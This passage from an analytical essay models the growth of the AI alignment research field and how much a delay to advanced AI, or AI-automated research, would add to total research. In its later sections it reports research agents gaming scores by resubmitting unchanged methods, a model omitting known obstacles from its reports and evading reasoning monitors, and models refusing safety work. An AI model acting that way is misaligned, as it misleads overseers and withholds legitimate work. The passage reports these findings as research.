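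That is a very large intake for a field of about 600 people. If only one fellow in eight took a full-time research job and nobody left, the field would grow by at least 40 percent in a year. But the total counts some people more than once, because fellows often move from one programme to the next, and it includes some short or remote programmes. MATS reports that 80 percent of its fellows from before 2025 went on to work in AI safety, but it is among the most selective programmes, and its earlier fellows entered a less crowded job market. Employers say they are short of senior people who can supervise beginners, and so hire very selectively.

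Anthropic gives one of the few figures that connect training to jobs. More than 200 people have taken part in its four-month safety fellowship since early 2025, and over 35 percent of fellows in past cohorts then joined the company to work full-time on AI safety. At that rate, about 70 of 200 fellows would join, compared with the 40 FTE that McAleese listed for Anthropic in 2025. The fellowships also add research time, about 67 research-years for 200 people working four months each.

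The amount of funding is less clear. A few dozen grantmakers worldwide distribute hundreds of millions of dollars a year for AI safety, and more than half of the philanthropic money probably comes from one funder, Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Its technical safety team recently tripled in a year, and the grantmaking staff at another funder, Longview Philanthropy, grew from four to ten. Both changes make it possible to fund more research, but grantmakers still say they pass over good projects because they have no time to assess them.

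A much larger sum may follow. Anthropic's seven founders have made non-binding pledges to eventually give away 80 percent of their shares, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. How much of this will go to alignment research, and when, is unknown. The pledges give some indication of how large the field could become in the 2030s, but almost none of how many people joined it in 2026.

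Growth has probably sped up. More people are finishing training, at least one large employer is hiring a good share of them, and funders have more staff to make grants. Growth of 30 or 40 percent in 2026 would fit this evidence, but so would 25 percent if most of the new fellows fail to find research jobs.

### How the error reaches the delay multiplier

With two headcounts N₁ and N₂ taken Δ years apart, the continuous growth rate is

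g = ln(N₂/N₁) / Δ

For McAleese's counts this gives g = 0.23. If each count is typically off by about 25 percent and the two errors are independent, the typical error in g is 0.25 × √2 / 3, or about 0.12. Yearly growth could then easily be anywhere from 12 to 42 percent, slightly wider than the 20 to 40 percent range. Some errors will cancel, because the same person made both counts and likely made similar mistakes in each. A longer gap between counts would reduce the error in g a great deal, to 0.035 for two equally rough headcounts ten years apart.

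A delay of d years multiplies cumulative effort by e^(gd), where g is the field's annual growth rate, so any error in g is multiplied by d in the exponent. If g is off by 0.12, the multiplier is off by about 13 percent for a one-year delay, by a factor of 1.4 for three years, and by a factor of 1.8 for five years.

The table applies four growth rates. The lowest is the recent rate implied by the 2025 list if every organisation has always had its present size. The next two are McAleese's fitted rates from 2025 and 2022, and the highest comes from leaving unaffiliated researchers out of the 2022 count.

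| Yearly growth | 1-year delay | 3-year delay | 5-year delay | 10-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1.15 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 21% | 1.21 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 6.7 |
| 28% | 1.28 | 2.1 | 3.4 | 11.8 |
| 40% | 1.40 | 2.7 | 5.4 | 28.9 |

For a one-year delay, the highest multiplier in the table is only 22 percent above the lowest. For a five-year delay it is 2.7 times the lowest, and for a ten-year delay about seven times. The choice among these growth rates therefore hardly matters for a delay of a year or less, but an estimate of what a ten-year delay would add depends mainly on the growth rate, which nobody has measured well.

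These multipliers depend on the assumption that the field grew at the same rate in the past as it will in the future. Better records of past work would make that assumption unnecessary, but they would narrow the range only a little. If the field has already done five years' worth of work at today's headcount, moving arrival from five years away to ten multiplies total research by 2.2 to 4.9, instead of 2.0 to 5.4.

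## Why research-years do not all count the same

In the totals so far, every research-year counts as equally useful. But two people may duplicate each other's work, and research done long before advanced AI exists may address the wrong problem. Some steps may also take years however many people work on them. Correcting for these problems can shrink the delay multiplier, leave it unchanged, or make headcount irrelevant.

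### Crowding

Twice as many researchers make twice as much progress only if they can split the work into different useful tasks and fit the results back together. A factory that doubles its workers, machines and land can make at least twice as many goods by doing everything twice. But as Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, a second copy of the same paper is worth almost nothing.

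Economists describe this with a crowding exponent, λ. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calls it the "stepping-on-toes parameter". If a field of N people produces useful work in proportion to N^λ, the total by date T is

U(T) = ∫ N(t)^λ dt = (N₀^λ / λg) · e^(λgT)

and a delay of d years multiplies it by e^(λgd), or (1 + r)^(λd). When λ is 1, there is no crowding, and a three-year delay in a field growing by 30 percent a year multiplies useful work by 2.2. When λ is 0.5, doubling the headcount raises output by only 41 percent, and the same delay multiplies useful work by about 1.5. In effect, the crowded field grows by 14 percent a year instead of 30.

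To measure λ, economists compare how quickly a technology improved with how much research went into it. They usually fit the equation

(1/A) · dA/dt = θ · A^(−β) · I^λ

where A is the level of the technology, I is the research input, θ is a constant and β describes how much harder new ideas become to find as the technology advances. (β concerns diminishing returns to the cumulative total, a separate matter from crowding.)

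Published estimates of λ vary widely. Sequeira and Neves (2020), in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, combined them and found an average of only about 0.2. They also found some evidence of publication bias. Estimates were higher in studies that measured research by labour, which is the relevant measure here.

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, studied the chess engine Stockfish from 2013 to 2024. They measured progress by how much less computing power the program needed to play at a given level, and research input by the number of tests completed each day on its main testing platform. They estimated λ at 0.39, with a standard error of 0.08. For productivity in the US economy, they estimated λ at 1.33, but the standard error was 0.82, so they could not rule out a λ of zero, which would mean the number of researchers made no difference.

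The estimate for the US economy is poor because productivity and the number of researchers rose almost in step. The correlation between them is 0.974, so 67 years of data contain about as much information as three independent observations. If both had grown exactly exponentially, we could estimate only the ratio of λ to β from the data. Crowding in alignment research would be hard to measure for the same reason. Even with a good measure of alignment progress, λ would be hard to estimate if the field had grown at a steady rate.

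The highest estimate comes from AI research. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, averaged Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's estimates for three subfields and got 1.40. At that value, doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast. This is possible because people in a larger field can share tools and build on each other's results. But Chan and colleagues warn that the underlying study measured labour by counting paper authors, which can miss work in neighbouring fields. The computing power available to researchers also grew quickly over the same period and may explain some of the progress.

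Other writers assume a value. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses 0.75 for technology as a whole, but acknowledges that crowding is hard to separate from the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

| λ | Where it comes from | Equivalent growth without crowding | Multiplier, 3-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Average of published estimates (Sequeira and Neves) | 5% | 1.2 |
| 0.39 | Chess engine (Erdil and colleagues) | 11% | 1.4 |
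| 0.5 | Illustration | 14% | 1.5 |
| 0.75 | Assumption in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* | 22% | 1.8 |
| 1 | No crowding | 30% | 2.2 |
| 1.4 | Three AI subfields (Chan and colleagues) | 44% | 3.0 |

None of these figures can be applied to alignment with much confidence. A chess program has a rating, and its developers can test thousands of small changes independently, but alignment researchers have no agreed score and disagree about what the problem is. Assuming only that λ is below 1 seems safer than picking a particular value.

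The uncertainty about λ matters more than the uncertainty about headcount growth. The exponent in the multiplier is λgd, so an error in λ has the same effect as the same proportional error in g. But λ varies by a factor of five, from 0.2 to 1, while g varies by a factor of 2.4 between 15 and 40 percent annual growth.

At very low values of λ, the formula also overestimates past work. With λ at 0.2 and 30 percent growth, it implies that the field has already done 19 years' worth of work at today's output, but a field that began 15 years ago would have done only about 10. For such a field, moving arrival from five years away to eight would multiply total useful work by 1.26, rather than the 1.17 given by the formula.

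### Work that has to happen in order

With a fixed λ above zero, enough people could still finish any project as quickly as they liked. Trammell finds this implausible. However many of today's engineers join a robot factory, they can't double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. Better tools, such as an accurate simulator of the production line, would let more of them work at once, but someone has to build those tools first. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually held technology back more than this limit on working in parallel has.

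Even a small amount of sequential work can limit the speed-up. Computer scientists call the rule Amdahl's law. If a fraction s of a job must happen in sequence and n workers share the rest, the job goes faster by a factor of

1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies this to science. If a tenth of the work is a chain of insights, each depending on the last, no number of workers can make the whole more than ten times as fast. A hundred workers already make it 9.2 times as fast, so the next thousand would add very little.

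Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the theory of alignment, thinks that sequential work is the main obstacle in alignment. In a toy model, he supposes that the problem takes 1,000 research-years. People can do 900 of them in parallel, in five-year pieces, but the other 100 consist of four projects that each take 25 years, however many people join. If advanced AI is 26 years away, bringing it forward by two years is fatal because it leaves only 24 years for the 25-year projects, even if doing so allows researchers to finish all 900 research-years of parallel work.

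Soares was arguing against researchers who justify work that speeds up AI by saying it helps alignment even more. Some of them expected talent and money to rush into alignment once dangerous AI was close. Soares replied that a rush would add research-years but not calendar years. His examples of slow work are general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry. He thinks each needed someone to spend years rethinking the basic concepts. He also suspects that a field sometimes has to train a new generation on flawed concepts before anyone can see past them. Observing how present AI systems behave is much easier to divide among many researchers.

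The field is already big enough to do the parallel work in the toy model, which would occupy 180 people for five years. McAleese counted 604 people in the field in 2025. Soares's more realistic version has 1,800 people working for ten years, with most of their effort wasted. A field of 604 growing by 30 percent a year would do those 18,000 research-years in a little over eight years, but the four slow projects would take almost 17 years more.

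Some readers of Soares's argument doubted that alignment resembles general relativity. Engineering often speeds up when more people join, as it did during wartime. A defender of Soares answered that engineers can divide up a problem only once somebody knows what a solution would look like, and that alignment hasn't reached this stage. But if nobody knows that yet, it is also hard to tell which projects are the slow ones. Researchers may find out through parallel work, in which case putting it off would also delay the slow work. Another reader thought that if AI capabilities rose gradually, a less rigorous craft of alignment might be good enough, and the deep theory could come later.

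Soares offers the 25 years as an illustration, and historical cases can't show how long the real chain is. People remember the theories that took one person a decade, and it is hard to know how much sooner a larger group would have found them.

### When a problem needs both years and research-years

Suppose solving alignment takes at least Y more calendar years and at least R more research-years. The field solves it once it has met both requirements. The earlier formula, which assumes exponential growth and no crowding, gives the time the field needs to do R more research-years.

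At 30 percent growth, the field of 100 people needed 12.6 years to do 10,000 research-years. With 200 people today, it would need 10.1.

| Minimum calendar years | People today | 10,000 research-years done | Problem solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100 | 12.6 years | 12.6 years |
| 8 | 200 | 10.1 years | 10.1 years |
| 15 | 100 | 12.6 years | 15 years |
| 15 | 200 | 10.1 years | 15 years |

If the research takes at least 8 years regardless of headcount and AI arrives in 11, the field of 100 researchers does not finish in time. It would finish if its headcount doubled today or if AI arrived two years later. If the minimum is 15 years and AI arrives in 13, only the two-year delay would be enough.

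Under Soares's argument, some delays have no value. With a 15-year minimum, delaying arrival from five years away to eight doesn't help, because the problem is still unsolved when AI arrives. When nobody knows the minimum, each extra calendar year adds some chance of reaching it. If the minimum were equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 50 years, and research-years were plentiful, each year of delay would add two percentage points to the chance of success, whether the field had 600 researchers or 60,000.

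### Researchers who do not add up

Soares has also argued that alignment researchers don't seem to "stack". The few who have a promising approach tend to have different ones, and progress on one does little to speed up the others. Ten such people working at the same time would each take about as long as they would alone.

More people would still help, because they could make more attempts. If each independent attempt has a 1 percent chance of succeeding before AI arrives, a hundred of them have a 63 percent chance that at least one succeeds, and two hundred have an 87 percent chance. But hiring only adds attempts, without improving the odds of each one as a delay would. The benefit of hiring also depends on the attempts being different. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

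People disagree about whether growth in the field makes research more varied. In a 2022 discussion, one critic of rapid growth said that research groups were multiplying but almost all of their research agendas were at least five years old. The critic had often heard leading researchers complain that their working environment had got worse as newcomers with less background joined. The critic also argued that large groups push people towards conformity, and that ten thousand people working from confused ideas would try to improve measures that had little to do with progress.

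If that were right, λ could be negative, meaning that adding people would slow the field down. Erdil and colleagues dismiss negative values as unrealistic for the US economy. In alignment, the complaint is more plausible for a year or two of very fast hiring than as a permanent rule, because experienced people spend much of their time training others during such a period.

The reply in the same discussion was that there were few agendas because so few people had tried to invent one. Cities produce more new ideas than small towns, and it would be a strange coincidence if the roughly 150 researchers then in the field were the ideal number. Newcomers might also copy existing agendas because they habitually defer to senior people, and a field could change that habit without shrinking. Neither side offered measurements, but both arguments imply that how a field grows affects the value of an extra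 research-year.

### Early work and late work

The value of research also depends on when people do it. Ord's 2014 essay *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* gives reasons for doing some kinds of work early and others late.

The reason for waiting is what Ord calls nearsightedness. It is hard to see what form a danger will take when it is still years away. Someone who spends a decade making one kind of AI safe may learn that developers are building another kind, that policy mattered more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway. Later researchers also have better tools. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

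Some work is worth more when done early. If a field is heading in the wrong direction, finding this out sooner saves more wasted effort. Ord calls this kind of work course setting. Training, better organisation and influence all bring benefits for longer if they come first. Recruitment can have an even greater benefit, because recruits go on to recruit others. Ord estimated that an early hour of movement building could well produce a hundred hours of later work. If a recruit's influence compounds at 30 percent a year, it takes about 17.6 years to grow a hundredfold.

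Ord's last reason for starting early is that some work has stages that must be done in order, which is also the reason Soares stresses. Ord was less sure of this than of anything else in the essay. The business examples he knew suggested starting a couple of years ahead at most, far less than Soares's 25 years.

Ord concluded in 2014 that people should spend the next decade mostly on setting the course and building the field, and leave most specific research until later. He allowed for some early research, to learn whether the danger was real and to win academic respect. At the time, a survey of 174 experts gave a median date of 2040 for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI. The decade Ord was planning for is now over, and Chan and colleagues expect AI systems to automate most AI research within a few years. On Ord's reasoning, the case for specific research is now much stronger than it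 was in 2014.

A simple way to model nearsightedness is to let the usefulness of research fade at a rate q for each year between the work and the arrival of AI. Work done at time t then counts for e^(−q(T − t)) of its full value, and the useful total is

∫ N₀ · e^(gt) · e^(−q(T − t)) dt = N₀ · e^(gT) / (g + q)

Discounting earlier work at a continuous rate q per year raises the share of useful work done in the last k years before arrival from 1 − e^(−gk) to 1 − e^(−(g + q)k), where g is the continuous growth rate of research. If work done ten years before arrival is worth a tenth as much as work done at the end, q is 0.23. With research growing 30 percent a year (g = 0.26), the last three years then account for 77 percent of all useful work, compared with 54 percent if all work counted equally.

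The delay multiplier, however, is still e^(gd), because g + q appears in both totals and cancels. A later arrival adds very relevant years at the end, but it also makes all the earlier work count for less, because that work is now further from the arrival. Together, these effects keep the useful total proportional to the headcount at arrival.

This means a delay can add very little useful research in a field that isn't growing. In the steady field of the first section, adding three years to the first ten raised the raw total by 30 percent. With q at 0.23, the same three years raise the useful total by less than 6 percent, because new work mostly replaces work that has gone out of date.

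If crowding and fading relevance both apply, a delay of d years multiplies the total useful work by e^(λgd), and the last k years contain a share of 1 − e^(−(λg + q)k). With λ at 0.5, q at 0.23 and 30 percent growth, the last three years contain two thirds of the useful work, but three more years raise the total by only about half. A large share of work in the final years therefore does not by itself show that a delay would be very valuable.

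The fading model leaves out the early work that Ord valued most. Someone who spends a year finding the right research direction, or recruiting people to pursue it, may contribute more than anyone does in the final year. But a total of research-years includes the year spent finding a direction as just one year, and doesn't include the year spent recruiting at all.

### Whether talent grows with the field

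A field could also double in size without doubling its number of exceptional researchers. McAleese's 2022 headcount prompted a discussion of this possibility, based on two rules of thumb about scientific publishing.

Lotka's law describes how many researchers publish a given number of papers. If C people publish one paper, about C/X^n publish X papers, where n is usually close to 2. McAleese found that n = 2.3 fitted posts on the Alignment Forum. About 80 people had written one post in six months, which implies about 16 with two posts and, on average, 0.4 with ten. If C doubles, the number of people at every level of output doubles, and so does total output.

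That result depends on McAleese's assumption that a field twice as large would have the same spread of output. Lotka's law describes that spread only at one time. If newcomers are less productive than the people already there, n rises and total output less than doubles. McAleese also acknowledged that posts are a poor measure of quality.

The other rule is Price's law, named after Derek de Solla Price, the historian who counted living scientists. It holds that the square root of the number of contributors produce half of the work. In a field of 400, that would be 20 people. One claim in the exchange was that output therefore rises only linearly while headcount rises exponentially. A reader corrected this, because the square root of an exponential is still an exponential:

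√(e^(gt)) = e^(gt/2)

With a crowding exponent of 0.5, research output is proportional to the square root of headcount. If headcount grows by 30 percent a year, output grows by 14 percent a year. After ten years, headcount would be 13.8 times as large and output 3.7 times as large.

Even the corrected version doesn't show that λ is 0.5, because Price's law describes how a field's work is divided, not how much work gets done. Total output would grow with the square root of headcount if each top contributor always produced the same amount. But Price's law could also hold if total output doubled whenever headcount did, as long as each top contributor produced more as the field grew.

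Earnings data give a more direct test. In *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, Ekerdt and Wu (2024) studied American researchers from 1960 to 2017, when researchers' share of the workforce tripled. People who left research for other graduate jobs had been earning less than those who stayed, which suggests that the researchers closest to leaving were weaker than average. Using a model of how people choose their education and careers, Ekerdt and Wu estimated that researchers' average ability fell by about 49 percent.

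If the number of researchers triples while their average ability halves, total ability rises by only about 50 percent. This has the same effect as a crowding exponent of about 0.39. At 30 percent growth, this drop in average ability would cut the multiplier for a three-year delay from 2.2 to about 1.4, even if researchers never got in each other's way.

The decline may be smaller in alignment. Ekerdt and Wu attribute it mainly to the expansion of college education, and find that selection among graduates slightly raised researchers' ability. Alignment employs a tiny share of the world's scientists and engineers, so it could grow many times over by attracting strong people from other fields. MATS's falling acceptance rate suggests that demand for places has grown faster than supply, though more applicants does not necessarily mean better ones. The first people to join an obscure field may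 be unusually gifted, but its obscurity may also have put off others who were just as good.

The talent and crowding corrections can overlap, so they should not simply be multiplied. When a study measures research input by headcount, its estimate of λ already reflects any decline in the average researcher's ability, as well as duplicated work. Applying Ekerdt and Wu's figure to that estimate would count the decline twice.

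## What changes when AI systems do the research

AI systems already do some alignment research, and the amount they could do is growing much faster than the human field. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li estimated for the research group Epoch AI how much work all the AI chips sold so far could do if they ran AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves). The estimated total rose 4.6-fold between mid-2025 and mid-2026.

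If AI labour on alignment grew 4.6-fold a year, about 78 percent (1 − 1/4.6) of all the alignment research done by AI systems before transformative AI would fall in the last year. For human research, growing at 30 percent a year, the last year's share is only 23 percent.

### Adding AI labour to the count

To put both kinds of labour in one total, let an AI research-year be the amount of AI work that is as useful as one person's research-year. Take a field of 1,000 people that has always grown by 30 percent a year. Suppose that AI becomes useful for alignment research one year from now, when it does as much as 100 people, and that its output then grows 4.6-fold a year. After s years, AI systems have done

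(A₀/h) · (e^(hs) − 1)

research-years, where A₀ is 100 and h is ln 4.6, or about 1.53.

| Years from now | People | AI labour, in people | Human research-years so far | AI research-years so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,300 | 100 | 4,950 | 0 |
| 2 | 1,690 | 460 | 6,440 | 240 |
| 3 | 2,200 | 2,120 | 8,370 | 1,320 |
| 4 | 2,860 | 9,730 | 10,890 | 6,310 |
| 5 | 3,710 | 44,780 | 14,150 | 29,280 |
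| 6 | 4,830 | 206,000 | 18,400 | 134,900 |

From about the third year, AI does more research per year than people do, and before the fifth year it has done more in total. By the sixth year, human work makes up 12 percent of all the research done. The starting figure of 100 people is a guess, but an error in it matters less than one might expect. If AI did the work of only 10 people when it first became useful, it would overtake human researchers less than two years later than in the table.

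The growth rate matters more, and the 4.6-fold figure measures hardware. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian account of the estimate, explains that Epoch AI calculates how many agents a chip could serve at once under ideal conditions. When Epoch AI ran a real model on one of Nvidia's newest chips, it got about half the calculated output. Epoch AI also expects growth to slow, because the chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added only 3.3 times as much capacity as those sold a year earlier. At 3.3-fold growth, the last year would contain 70 percent of the AI work. Crowding would also reduce the last year's share. With a crowding exponent of 0.5, 4.6-fold growth in labour produces only 2.1 times as much research, and the share falls to 53 percent.

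Alignment research also gets only a small part of the world's chips, and that part could grow or shrink. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the value of the coding agents that OpenAI's researchers use has recently doubled about every month. That rate can't last long, since it would mean a 4,096-fold increase in a year, but it shows how quickly one company can redirect computing power to research. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, estimates that at most nearly 2 billion agents could soon exist, if they all ran on cheap models. One in a million of those would be about 2,000 agents, twice the number of human researchers in the example, though cheap models may not be good at research.

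### A later window and a longer one

The automation window is the time between AI becoming useful for alignment research and the arrival of AI dangerous enough to need the results. In the example, the window opens after one year. If dangerous AI arrives after four years, the window lasts three. A one-year delay can then have very different effects.

If all AI progress is delayed by a year, useful AI researchers arrive a year late. The window between their arrival and that of dangerous systems is still three years long, so the delay adds only human work. If AI becomes useful on schedule and only the dangerous systems come later, the extra year falls at the end of the window, when AI labour is most plentiful.

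| | Human research-years | AI research-years | Total | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 10,890 | 6,310 | 17,200 | 1.0 |
| Whole schedule slides by one year | 14,150 | 6,310 | 20,460 | 1.2 |
| Window closes one year later | 14,150 | 29,280 | 43,430 | 2.5 |
| Window opens one year earlier, no delay | 10,890 | 29,280 | 40,170 | 2.3 |

Lengthening the window adds eight times as many research-years as shifting it. Starting the window a year earlier adds nearly as much research as ending it a year later, and it doesn't require anyone to delay AI. Someone who makes present systems useful for alignment research sooner could therefore add nearly as much work as someone who delays advanced AI.

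A delay adds more research if chip production continues while models stop improving. By the time AI became useful, 4.6 times as many agents would be available, and the AI total would be about 29,000 research-years. AI's contribution stays unchanged only if the delay holds back both hardware and models.

AI labour could also shorten the window, because the same systems can speed up the research that makes AI more capable. If this brought dangerous AI forward from year four to year three, the AI total would fall from 6,310 to 1,320. Evidence is mixed on whether this acceleration has begun. *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (Mathur, 2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, said in November that AI's help in building its successors was behind the recent leap in the company's models. A month earlier, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google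 DeepMind's safety report on one of those models, had found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research.

### What AI researchers could do in 2026

The strongest evidence for counting AI labour comes from an experiment on faults that researchers already know how to measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set agents running Claude Opus 4.8 to work on ten such faults, including deception, agreeing with users' mistakes, and complying with disguised harmful requests. The faults were in small open models.

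Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours and could read one another's results. An agent would propose a training method, train the model for about half an hour on one chip, and receive a score based on three to five safety tests. The score measured how far the method closed the gap between the untrained model and a perfect one. A method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, knowledge or ability to follow instructions did not count. For all ten faults, the top method also beat the untrained model on another test the agents had never seen.

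For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours developing ideas. Together, their ideas covered seven of the faults. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. At about $4 an hour for each agent, that AI labour cost roughly $130, excluding the chips used for training, compared with $1,200 for eight hours of a researcher's time.

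These figures are not a sound basis for an exchange rate between AI labour and research-years, because the people could not test their ideas and revise them, which is most of what a researcher does in a normal week. The AI result was also the best of about 150 methods with noisy scores, so it was partly luck. Even so, Chen and colleagues found no benefit from giving the agents a human idea to start from. In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. It raised the model's score on a behavioural audit to 65 percent, close to the 72 percent of the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training.

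All these tasks had an automatic score and a quick test, but some dangerous behaviour may appear only after an AI has worked on something for days. A three-day test takes 144 times as long as a half-hour one. More agents can run more tests at once, but they can't shorten a series in which each test depends on the last. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment would then improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. One reply is that capability researchers face the same difficulty, since finding out whether an AI can do week-long tasks takes about a week.

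AI systems do much worse at deciding which research is worth doing. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), experienced safety researchers scored research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and scored the proposals again. *TASTE* uses 92 pairs of proposals in which the researchers were confident and the scores were at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Another researcher would pick the higher-scored proposal an estimated 77 percent of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best model, picked it 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

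With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten points either way, so even Fable 5 may have done little better than chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. The effect of a 17-point gap can also grow over successive choices. A project that needed five such choices in a row to go right would succeed 27 percent of the time at 77 percent accuracy and 8 percent of the time at 60 percent.

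Agreement with today's researchers is an imperfect standard, because a model with better judgement would also disagree with them. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that better judgement explains the low scores. It compares more than 90,000 AI-written proposals in four research areas with the papers that people in those areas went on to publish. Experts who didn't know which was which rated the AI proposals closest to the human papers on presentation and furthest behind on expected success. Proposals with ideas that no human paper shared did worst. When a proposal reads well but probably won't work, someone has to spend time studying it to find that out.

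### The supervision limit

AI produced more than 75 percent of Google DeepMind's production code in autumn 2026, according to *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026), a Russian article on the October report, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person's contribution. Staff handed the rest over to an agent completely, a share that had risen from 7.5 percent in April to 11.9 percent in September. A person checked every change before release, including those made by agents.

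Handing 12 percent of the work to AI would let the same staff make at most 1.14 times as many changes if the other 88 percent took as much human time as before. In practice, an AI draft probably saves some time on the rest too. But software is a favourable case because a program usually either passes its tests or fails them, and there is no such test for a theory of why a model behaves well.

Suppose AI research counts only once a person has checked it. Let m be the number of AI researchers whose work one person can supervise full-time, and p the share of the field's time that goes into supervision. The useful AI labour at any moment is then

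min(A(t), m · p · N(t))

where A(t) is the AI labour available and N(t) is the number of people. As long as AI labour is scarce, it all counts. Once there is more than people can check, useful AI labour grows only as fast as m · p · N(t), and with m and p fixed this means as fast as human headcount.

If one person can supervise ten AI researchers and everyone in the field spends one day a week supervising, the field gives up a fifth of its own research and can check the work of two AI researchers per member. In the running example, AI labour passes this limit about two years and seven months after the window opens. Keeping the window open for a fourth year then adds about 6,500 checked AI research-years, compared with about 23,000 without the limit. In the long run, AI nearly triples what each person gets done, but a year's delay again multiplies the total by only 1.3.

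Better methods of supervision could raise m. If m doubled every year while the field grew by 30 percent, checked AI work would grow 2.6-fold a year, and the last year would again contain most of it. Chen and colleagues needed better supervision because their agents produced 1,601 research methods, far too many for people to inspect by rerunning them. Before each training run, the agent wrote a short paper describing its method, and another AI compared the paper with the code. Afterwards, AI monitors reviewed the record of every run and identified 39 cases of cheating, or 2.4 percent. In most of them, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance.

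Supervision could also get harder as models improve. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely than its predecessor to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It was also better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. A supervisor who can't rely on an agent's own account has to look at the work itself, and so can oversee fewer agents.

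### Does early human work still matter?

If AI work counts in full, human research looks almost irrelevant. In the example, if dangerous AI arrives after six years, AI systems do as much research in the last five weeks as people have done in the history of the field. A funder who believed this might stop paying for research now and save the money to buy AI labour later.

However, the agents in Chen and colleagues' study depended heavily on earlier human work. People had built the tests that the agents used to check whether a method worked. Of the methods for stopping a model from agreeing with users' mistakes, 98 percent built on an approach that human researchers had published in 2023. When Chen and colleagues removed the agents' initial survey of the literature, the share of the safety gap that the agents closed fell from 29.4 to 20.7 percent, though this compares only one run with the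 survey and one without it.

Simply adding up research-years undervalues human work that makes all later AI research more productive. If someone spends a year building a test that makes AI research 1 percent more useful, the gain is 63 research-years with a three-year window and 293 with a four-year one. This is Ord's argument for setting the direction of research early, before a much larger workforce follows it. The argument doesn't apply to human research that AI could quickly repeat.

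The opposite position is that much AI work on alignment shouldn't be counted like human work. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated research could fail even if the AI systems never sabotage it. Alignment includes many loosely defined tasks that are hard to supervise, so the results could look convincing and still contain serious errors that neither people nor AI systems notice. Researchers who know they haven't found a solution can hold back the next system, but those who miss an error may release it, so on this view some AI research-years should be subtracted from the total.

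More AI checkers may not help, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. If ten independent reviewers each overlook an error one time in five, all ten will overlook it about once in ten million. Ten copies with the same blind spot will overlook it as often as one copy does. People share blind spots too, especially if they trained in the same few programmes, but less than copies of one model do.

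The direct evidence on sabotage is reassuring so far. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four advanced models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company, and confirmed no cases. Two of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, often refused to do safety work. This reduces the safety work they do, but the refusals are visible. The results don't address honest mistakes, which are Bowkis and colleagues' main worry.

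We can also infer little from this evidence about far more capable systems. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, said in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because models aren't yet really superhuman. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a group that studies how to control untrusted AI, said that basic methods for overseeing stronger AI had worked better than expected, but that a lot would start to break down once models were far beyond human ability. In terms of the supervision limit, m could rise for several years and then collapse near the end of the window, when AI labour is most abundant.

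The evidence from 2026 supports counting AI labour on problems that have a reliable test, and on other problems only to the extent that people can check the work. If alignment requires solving both kinds of problem, the part that depends on human judgement could determine when the research is finished. If that part needs another 10,000 human research-years, a field of 1,000 people growing by 30 percent a year would take 4.9 years to complete it, however many AI researchers worked on the rest.

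## How more research changes the probability of catastrophe

If the alignment field grows by 30 percent a year, a three-year delay multiplies the total research done before transformative AI by 2.2. How much this reduces the probability of catastrophe depends on how much research the problem requires. The extra work could remove most of the risk if researchers were already close to a solution, but it would remove almost none if they needed a thousand times more work than they had done. Estimating the reduction therefore requires a response function, which gives the probability of catastrophe for each amount of cumulative research.

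A response function has to keep two uncertainties apart: whether researchers will solve alignment in time, and what will happen if they don't. Let s be the chance that they solve it before transformative AI arrives, u the probability of catastrophe if they fail, and v the probability of catastrophe if they succeed. Then

P(catastrophe) = (1 − s) · u + s · v

The last term covers catastrophes that a solution wouldn't prevent, such as a government using obedient AI to seize power. A delay that raises s by Δs lowers the probability of catastrophe by Δs · (u − v).

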